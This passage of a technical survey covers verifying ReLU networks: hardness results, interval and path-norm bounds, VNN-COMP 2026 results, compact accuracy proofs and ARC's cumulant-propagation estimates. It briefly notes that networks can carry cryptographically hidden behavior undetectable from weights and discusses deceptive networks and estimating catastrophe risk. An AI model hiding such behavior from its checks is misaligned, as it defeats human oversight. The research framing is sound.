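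Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof, although Katz and colleagues had already repaired the second half in a follow-up paper. For the first half, the original proof used the violating input as evidence without showing that such an input can be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons. Given a pattern, one can use linear programming to check quickly whether any input with that pattern violates the property. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, since one can try all the patterns.

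The second half encodes logical formulas as networks. For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression

1 − σ(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

equals 1 if the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is true and 0 otherwise. One output of the network adds up these values for all the clauses. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up σ(x_i) − σ(2x_i − 1) for every variable. On the interval from 0 to 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. An input for which the first output equals the number of clauses and the second is zero exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

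The problem remains hard even for simple architectures. The network in this construction has only one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange proved that a single output is enough for NP-hardness. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) strengthened this result by showing that, with one hidden layer and one output, proving that no violation exists is hard for every input set D_in that contains an open set.

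Those networks are shallow but may be very wide. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is also NP-complete for networks with at most four neurons per layer, if the depth can grow. They use a small network that simulates a computer program when applied repeatedly. One number stores the program's memory as base-4 digits, with 1 standing for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1, so the bits 1011 become 0.3133. A gap separates numbers that begin with 1 from numbers that begin with 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit. A fourth coordinate flags any input on which the simulation reads an invalid digit.

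If such a network is applied repeatedly with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it ever reaches a forbidden state. This matters for controllers, which repeatedly act on the results of their own decisions. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of certification grows with depth or the number of steps, not width. That holds for their narrow networks, but in a network with one hidden layer, the difficulty can only come from the width and the number of inputs.

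Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have hidden behavior that no efficient procedure can detect, even with access to the full weights.

Some networks can be verified in practice even though the general problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems in the standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

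### One correct set of weights is enough

The verifier takes one set of weights and derives a bound on the function they compute. These proofs don't refer to other parameters that might compute the same function, so a certificate doesn't require identifiability. A network can be certified even if it has always-on neurons and continuous hidden symmetries, or contains neurons that have no effect.

The weights do have to be those of the network in question, or close enough for the earlier argument about reconstructed copies to apply.

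Non-uniqueness can even help a verifier. The network σ(1 − σ(1 − x)) also computes the ramp. For inputs from −1 to 2, interval bounds place 1 − x between −1 and 2, the first neuron's output between 0 and 2, the second neuron's input between −1 and 1, and its output between 0 and 1. This proves r(x) ≤ 1.2 without any linear relaxation or split. Since the two networks compute the same function, the proof also covers σ(x) − σ(x − 1). To use this trick on a larger network, one would first have to find a convenient equivalent network and prove that it is equivalent.

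### Equivalent networks with different bounds

The example also shows that the same fact can be easier to prove for one network than for an equivalent one. Even if we restrict the inputs to the interval from 0 to 2, interval bounds give −1 to 2 for σ(x) − σ(x − 1) but the exact range, 0 to 1, for σ(1 − σ(1 − x)).

These two networks have different architectures, but hidden symmetries can have the same effect within one architecture. Take the earlier three-neuron network and the version with all its signs reversed:

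σ(2x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) and σ(−2x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) + σ(x₁ + x₂).

Let x₁ range from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. In the first network, only the first neuron is ever active, so interval bounds give the exact range, 2 to 4. In the second network, the last two neurons range from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, so interval bounds give 1 to 5.

In exact arithmetic, rescaling a neuron does not change the interval bounds on the network's output. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 makes its interval 100 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 cancels the factor. Reordering neurons does not change the bounds either, so only other changes to the parameters or architecture can tighten or loosen them.

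A stronger method can remove some of these differences. In the reversed three-neuron network, the two active neurons are on throughout the region, so their outputs are exactly x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂. A linear bound uses their sum, 2x₂, which again gives the range 2 to 4. Linear relaxations also recover the exact range for the ramp on the interval from 0 to 2.

Even strong verifiers can find one version of a network harder than another. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, deliberately creates such cases. It takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify, by replacing neurons that never switch within D_in with neurons that do. For example, a neuron that computes σ(2x) for inputs between 0 and 1 is always on, and the verifier can treat it as 2x. But on the same inputs,

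2x = σ(2x − 1) − σ(1 − 2x) + 1,

and here both neurons switch at x = ½. The function hasn't changed, but the verifier may now have to split where it didn't before.

### Lipschitz bounds that survive rescaling

Another way to prove robustness is to bound how quickly the output can change. A Lipschitz bound is a number K such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. If a classifier's margin is 0.5 at some image and the margin has Lipschitz bound K, the classifier's choice can't change within a distance of 0.5/K.

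The standard bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This works because the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. For the network

f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂),

the first weight matrix is the identity, with norm 1, and the second is (1, 1), with norm √2. The product is about 1.41, which is the best possible bound because f has slope (1, 1) where both neurons are on.

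Rescaling the first neuron by 100 changes the first matrix to (100, 0; 0, 1), with norm 100, and the second to (0.01, 1), with norm just over 1. The function is the same, but the product of the norms rises to about 100. With a margin of 0.5, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.35 to 0.005. A larger factor would reduce it further, so a poor choice among equivalent weights can make this kind of guarantee useless.

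The earlier representation of outputs as sums over paths solves this problem. The path norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the path values. In the example, there are two paths, both with value 1, so the path norm is 2. After rescaling, the value of the first path is 100 × 0.01, which is still 1. The path norm also gives a Lipschitz bound,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (path norm) × (largest change in any one input).

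In the example, this bound is exact, because raising both inputs by 0.1 can raise the output by 0.2.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended this bound from simple layered networks to most modern ReLU architectures, including those with skip connections and pooling but not attention. They also proved that, for layered networks without biases, the path norm never exceeds the product of the matrix norms, where a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the example, this product is 2 before rescaling and 101 afterwards. Some rescaling always makes the two bounds equal, so the path norm is the smallest product that rescaling can give.

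A large network has an enormous number of paths, but one doesn't have to list them. For a network without pooling, one can instead replace every weight and bias by its absolute value and evaluate the network on an input of all ones. In the example, this gives 1 + 1 = 2.

Because the path norm adds absolute values, it does not account for cancellation between paths or for neurons that are never on together. The three-neuron network above has a path norm of 6, but the best possible bound is 2. Its three neurons are never all on because their inputs add up to zero. The path norm can also differ between equivalent networks. For the ramp, the paths that start at the input give a bound of 2 when it is written as σ(x) − σ(x − 1) and 1 when it is written as σ(1 − σ(1 − x)).

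Bounds for large networks can be extremely loose. Gonon and colleagues used the path norm to bound the generalization error of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and their bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Removing many of the weights reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

Paths can also help to transfer a certificate to a modified network. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, considered two sets of parameters, θ and θ′, in which no weight or bias changes from positive to negative or the reverse. They proved that

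‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁.

Here Φ(θ) is the list of all path values, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value of any input entry. Suppose a network has a certified margin of 0.5 on inputs between −1 and 1, and the absolute differences between its path values and those of a compressed version add up to 0.2. The bound limits the combined change in all outputs to 0.2, so the compressed network still has a margin of at least 0.3.

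Removing weights (pruning) or rounding them toward zero satisfies the sign condition. The total difference in path values then equals the difference between the two path norms, so computing it takes only two evaluations.

The same idea can be used to find weights that are safe to remove. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.001. Removing either has the same effect, but a rule that removes the smallest weights would remove only the second. Gonon and colleagues instead rank weights by the total absolute value of the paths through them. On ResNet18, this matched the accuracy of the usual rule when they removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the weights. When they rescaled the neurons at random before removing any weights, the usual rule removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the path-based rule removed the same weights as before.

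Scale also affects training, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 100 makes the loss 100 times as sensitive to its outgoing weight. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) looks for a rescaling that suits training.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100.

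α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2,344 out of 2,400 points. It combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it adjusts the slopes of the relaxations by gradient ascent. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with about 2,279 points. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with about 1,814 and 1,726 points.

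The winner solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. It proved that the network had the desired property in 1,982 of them and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. It solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The table shows five of these 13 and nine of the other 11.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
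| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video) | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 100% | 94.8% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
| MetaRoom (indoor scenes) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% |
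| SoundnessBench (synthetic) | 1.7 million | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| cGAN (generated images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CORA (digits, small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
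| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

On the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property. The winner also solved 91.7 per cent of the problems in an object-detection benchmark and 63.3 per cent of those in another benchmark, which the proposer had built partly from problems that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve in 1,000 seconds.

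The tools don't have to supply proofs that an independent program can check, though the organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, but SobolBox still received full marks on TLLVerifyBench.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the winner reported 123. But the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same result as ACT. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. To test for such errors, SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN incurred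 one. Rounding errors can also cause disagreements, especially when a network barely satisfies or violates a property.

### Why parameter count is misleading

The winner solved all of the VGG-16 instances but only 61.5 per cent of the vision transformer instances, even though VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters. This is mainly because the number of parameters doesn't determine how many neurons can switch within D_in. For example, both neurons of σ(x) − σ(x − 1) are on throughout the interval from 1.2 to 1.8, so the network computes x − (x − 1) = 1 and no neurons need to be split. A network with a hundred million parameters is just as easy to verify if D_in is so small that none of its neurons switch.

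The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel directly affects only a small part of the first layer. About three quarters of the network's parameters are in a single fully connected layer, which requires large matrix multiplications but doesn't by itself create more cases for a verifier to consider. The result covers only 18 instances, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. It shows that verifiers can handle a network of this size for some properties, but they may fail on larger changes to the same images.

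The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. TLLVerifyBench includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces. This is impossible with thousands of inputs, because halving each of 3,072 input ranges just once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

The vision transformers are hard to verify, although their designers deliberately kept them small. Attention multiplies computed quantities together and applies the softmax function, so the verifier has to relax these operations as well as the ReLUs. The models have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the designers replaced the usual layer normalization with a form of normalization that is easier to analyse. They also removed the images that a simple linear method could verify, so 61.5 per cent is an underestimate for ordinary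 images. Even so, the models classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly, and the instances allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen did this for the benchmark that had a solution rate of 63.3 per cent. One of its networks classifies 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value alters the answer. A network with the same design, trained for larger changes of up to 8/255, is considerably less accurate. It is correct on 57.2 per cent of the images and provably robust on 35.5 per cent.

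### What local robustness leaves unproved

Most certificates for image classifiers cover only small regions around chosen images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so boxes of radius 2/255 around all 10,000 test images would fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible images. Realistic photographs also occupy only a tiny part of this space, so this fraction is not the probability that a new photograph falls inside a box. But two photographs of the same cat will almost never agree to within 2/255 at every pixel, so certificates for the test images hardly ever cover a new photograph.

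One can run the verifier again on each new photograph. A successful run proves that the network gives all nearby images the same class, but not that the class is correct, since a network that labels every image "cat" would pass on every photograph.

Limiting pixel values to small changes also excludes many changes that people consider minor. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 2/255. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements instead, but its specifications allow movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

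In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. The certificate covers only the small network, and only for inputs in the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of automatically generated rewordings. A person might choose a different rewording whose vector lies outside the box, and the certificate would not cover it.

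Some certificates do cover every input that matters. The Cersyve benchmark contains control tasks with two to six state variables, and its properties cover the whole bounded range of states. The winner proved the property in six of the twelve instances and found a counterexample in the other six. Such proofs are possible partly because the networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. They also depend on engineers being able to write the conditions for a safe state as inequalities, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for the set of photographs that show a cat.

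## Proving or estimating average performance from the weights

Certificates for small regions don't establish how often a network is right on ordinary inputs. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the network on random inputs whose correct answers are known and count the errors, which doesn't require the weights.

### What a random test establishes

Suppose a classifier gets 9,800 of 10,000 independent test inputs right. The earlier margin from Hoeffding's inequality limited the error in one direction. To cover both directions, we replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), so with 99 per cent confidence the true accuracy is within about 1.6 percentage points of 98 per cent. This margin does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

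The inequality assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use, that their labels are correct, and that nobody used them to train or choose the network.

A margin of 1.6 points is too wide if failures must be extremely rare. A perfect test score gives a somewhat tighter bound, by the same calculation as for the copy that agreed with the original on 459 inputs. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 2,200. To show that it is below one in a million with the same confidence, we would need about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

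The result also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 test photographs were taken at night and all 200 errors were among them. If half of the photographs in actual use are taken at night, accuracy falls from 98 to about 75 per cent.

### Replacing the sample with a calculation

Someone who has the weights and a formula for the input distribution can sometimes calculate the average instead. For the earlier one-neuron network

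f(x) = 3σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + 5,

with both inputs uniform between 0 and 2, the neuron is on in a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. Its average output in the triangle is 2/3. This gives the expected value stated earlier, 3 × ¼ × ⅔ + 5 = 5.5, whereas an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss it by about 0.01.

A large network has far too many linear regions to treat one by one, so researchers have tried to prove a lower bound on its average performance or to estimate that average without a proof.

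### Compact proofs of accuracy

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, one can always prove its accuracy by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. Gross and colleagues investigated whether understanding how a network works makes a shorter proof possible.

Gross and colleagues studied small transformers with one layer, one attention head and no ReLU neurons. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions in a sequence. The task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. For K = 4 there are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, few enough to try them all. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92 per cent.

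They first worked out how the models solve the task. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers it attends to into its output. For the sequence 3, 10, 48, 50, the number 50 gets about 92 per cent of the attention and 48 gets most of the rest, so the model outputs 50.

Each proof then has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights, which gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

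One of the proofs uses the fact that attention takes averages. If a model is right on suitable sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers. For the sequence 3, 10, 48, 50, it is enough to check sequences such as 3, 3, 3, 50 and 48, 48, 48, 50. The computation then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64, instead of the fifth power.

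Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each, which can make the bound much too low. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is about 5. When y = 1, the first is 5 and the second is about 0. Adding the two separate minimums gives a bound of about 0, although the sum is always about 5. If the second term varies by at most 0.1 around its average for each y, moving that average into the first term before taking minimums raises the bound to 4.9. This trick roughly doubled the accuracy that one family of proofs could guarantee.

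| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Further simplify the attention and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 28.3% |

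The researchers tried 102 strategies, the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter ones. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be better for models that more closely matched the researchers' simplified description.

### Errors that compound on paper

Small unexplained parts of a model weakened the bounds that shorter proofs could give. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates that product well. Simplifying each factor before multiplying would save work, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

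For example, if 100 errors of size 0.01 have independent random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 1. To rule out the worst case, a proof must give a reason why the errors in this particular model partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behavior.

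The method extended to longer sequences. For K = 20, trying every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the proof based on three different numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent. However, the estimated accuracy of these models averaged 99.5 per cent, so a test on 10,000 random sequences would usually support a higher figure, about 98 per cent.

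The proof gives a lower figure but removes the 1 per cent risk of an unlucky sample, at least in exact arithmetic. It also shows which sequences the model gets right, so one can recalculate the bound for a different mix of sequences. For K = 4, the proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent leaves 4.7 per cent of the sequences unproved. If a new distribution makes no sequence more than twice as likely as before, the unproved sequences together have a probability of at most 9.4 per cent, so the accuracy is at least 90.6 per cent.

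### Proofs for ReLU layers

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later extended compact proofs to ReLU neurons in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The attention is held constant, which leaves a layer of 512 ReLU neurons between linear maps. The networks were known to answer all 3,481 possible questions correctly. The researchers aimed to explain the ReLU layer well enough to bound its behavior without trying every question.

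The explanation is that the layer calculates an area. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, a neuron adds roughly

σ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of c, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on c. Here k is one of a few frequencies, and the angle φ differs from neuron to neuron. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

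∫ σ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, using σ(t) = (t + |t|)/2. The linear part is easy to describe exactly. The absolute value part gives a curve with a slope of at most 2, so its height changes by at most twice the horizontal distance moved. Adding up these maximum changes over all the rectangles bounds the error for every a, b and c at once, and takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

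In the main example, the proved bound on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures part of the computation. But the bound applies to only one component and doesn't guarantee any particular level of accuracy for the whole network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each input is a pair of rearrangements of five objects, and the correct output is the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 input pairs.

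Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. Because of its symmetry, the idealised network has the same margin on every input pair, so one run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds that bound, the real network must be right. This resembles transferring a certificate from a copy to the original, as described earlier, except that here the program has both sets of weights and can bound the difference.

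Of the 100 trained networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy. About half received a guarantee of zero, although exhaustive checking showed that these networks were accurate too. Many of them did not follow the explanation. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all the pairs, so the practical saving was small. However, the time for exhaustive checking grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the time for the program grows only with the square.

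### Larger models

Researchers wrote these explanations by hand, which is impractical for a large model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe another model's internal activity at many layers as a combination of features. As in the earlier bound for reconstructed networks, each layer can multiply the error in this description and add new error. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual ReLU-type layers but not for the whole model, because the accumulated errors were too large. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had also called scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem.

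Another option is to build the network and its explanation together. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian, 2026) does this for functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The algorithm finds a circuit of logical operations from a partial table of correct answers, then translates the circuit exactly into a ReLU network. Under certain conditions, the error over the complete table shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of known answers.

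One of these conditions is that the function breaks down into stages that each depend on only a few inputs. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the data were generated, as do the theorems about teacher networks. The circuit can be used to explain what the network computes, but the bound on the network's error comes from the sample.

### Following a distribution through a network

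The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has given up on strict proof to avoid compounding worst cases. In May 2026, its researchers published a method for estimating a random network's average output from its weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The networks have random weights and no biases, and their inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The method estimates the average over inputs for one particular set of weights, not an average over all possible networks.

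With one hidden layer, the answer is exact. A neuron's input wᵀx is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, so its average output is

E[σ(wᵀx)] = ‖w‖/√(2π).

For w = (3, 4), the length ‖w‖ is 5 and the neuron's average output is about 1.99. Multiplying each neuron's average by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives the network's average output.

The second hidden layer is harder because its inputs are no longer Gaussian. Take the network

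σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)).

The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826. If we treat it as Gaussian, we estimate an average output of 0.826/√(2π) ≈ 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282.

Cumulants describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and all higher cumulants of a Gaussian are zero. In the example, the third cumulant is zero by symmetry, but the fourth is not, and correcting for it lowers the estimate from 0.329 to about 0.313. Cumulant propagation calculates the approximate cumulants of each layer's outputs, up to a chosen order K, from those of the layer before.

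The approximation improves with width because a neuron in a wide random layer adds up many small contributions, which makes its input nearly Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K for networks of width n. But higher orders take much more computation, since there are about n³ third-order cumulants, or 17 million for n = 256. The best version of the method runs n times faster by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form.

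### A gain by a factor of the width

Sampling has to run the network about 1/ε² times to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run multiplies by n × n matrices, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a tolerance ε² no larger than about 1/n². The constants can depend heavily on depth, so the speedup is guaranteed only for sufficiently wide networks.

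The theorem also requires polynomial activation functions, such as t², so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. The researchers expect that they can extend the proof to other activation functions, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

They tested ReLU networks with widths of up to 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Its mean squared error was typically 10 to 100 times smaller for the same number of operations, and sometimes more than 100 times smaller. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

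These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The actual running time was less favorable because operations that make up a small part of the count took most of the time. The researchers expect a better implementation to fix this.

### An estimate without a certificate

Cumulant propagation estimates the average but doesn't prove how close the estimate is to the true average for a particular network. The theorem bounds the mean squared error over random weights. If this mean is ε², then at most 1 per cent of random networks have an error above 10ε on a given output. The theorem gives no guarantee for a trained or designed network, because its weights aren't drawn at random.

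Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network fixed in advance, including one built to be deceptive, because its 1 per cent chance of failure concerns the choice of test inputs. Cumulant propagation gives up this generality for speed on typical random networks.

Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). For p below 1/N, this is more than 100 per cent, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. For probabilities near two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent using the same computing power as 5,695 samples, while sampling would have had an error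 of about 1,000 per cent.

This is the application that interests the Alignment Research Center most. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would come from the weights because an ordinary test might contain no catastrophic cases. But the estimator would have to stay accurate while the model is trained to lower the estimate, and good average accuracy over random weights is little evidence that it would.

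### Trained networks

Training gives the weights structure that the random model doesn't describe. The researchers used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once the smaller network's weights are no longer random.

Results for transformers also suggest caution. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier work by the same research group, reports that methods using the internals of one- to four-layer transformers estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than more sophisticated black-box methods.

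The Alignment Research Center's long-term aim rests on a conjecture discussed in *Competing with sampling*. Roughly, if one can estimate an average by sampling, one should be able to estimate it at least as well by reasoning about the network's structure. For trained networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect the estimator to need information about how training produced the weights. They propose separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work. The center's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to a much harder inductive step.

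### The weights don't contain the input distribution

The weights determine the function but not how often each input occurs. The one-neuron network from the start of this section has an expected output of 5.5 if both inputs are uniform between 0 and 2. The expected output is 5 if both are uniform between 0 and 1, because the neuron is then always off, and 6.75 if both are uniform between 1 and 2.

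The input distribution can matter even for a nearly perfect network. The Max-of-K models reliably copy only numbers above about 6. With K = 4, only about one uniformly random sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so errors on those sequences would hardly affect the average. The 99.92 per cent average could therefore be badly misleading for someone who compares only small numbers.

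All the successful examples use distributions that someone can write down, such as uniform sequences or Gaussian inputs. Board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics may also allow this. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or for their correct labels. Running a network on every photograph in a stored collection gives its exact accuracy on that collection, but estimating its accuracy on new photographs still depends on sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list distributions known only through examples as a separate open problem.

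Like worst-case certificates, compact proofs and cumulant propagation start from one set of weights and don't need unique parameters. The earlier three-neuron network is an example:

σ(2x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂).

The network's weight vectors have lengths 2, √2 and √2, so its average output with standard Gaussian inputs is (2 + 2√2)/√(2π), or about 1.93. Reversing the signs of all these vectors changes the weights but not the function or the lengths, so the calculation gives 1.93 again.

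In deeper networks, a proved bound or an estimate may differ between sets of weights that compute the same function, as interval bounds do. To extend the estimates to trained networks, researchers may need to know how training arrived at the weights, but they would not need to prove that no other weights compute the same function.

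## Certified networks as they actually run

The uniqueness theorems and most of the certificates described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer that runs the network stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function from f_θ. A proof about f_θ doesn't automatically apply to the function the computer computes.

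### The order of addition

The earlier sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision, the default in most machine learning software. Just above 2²⁴, this format can represent only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If a program adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

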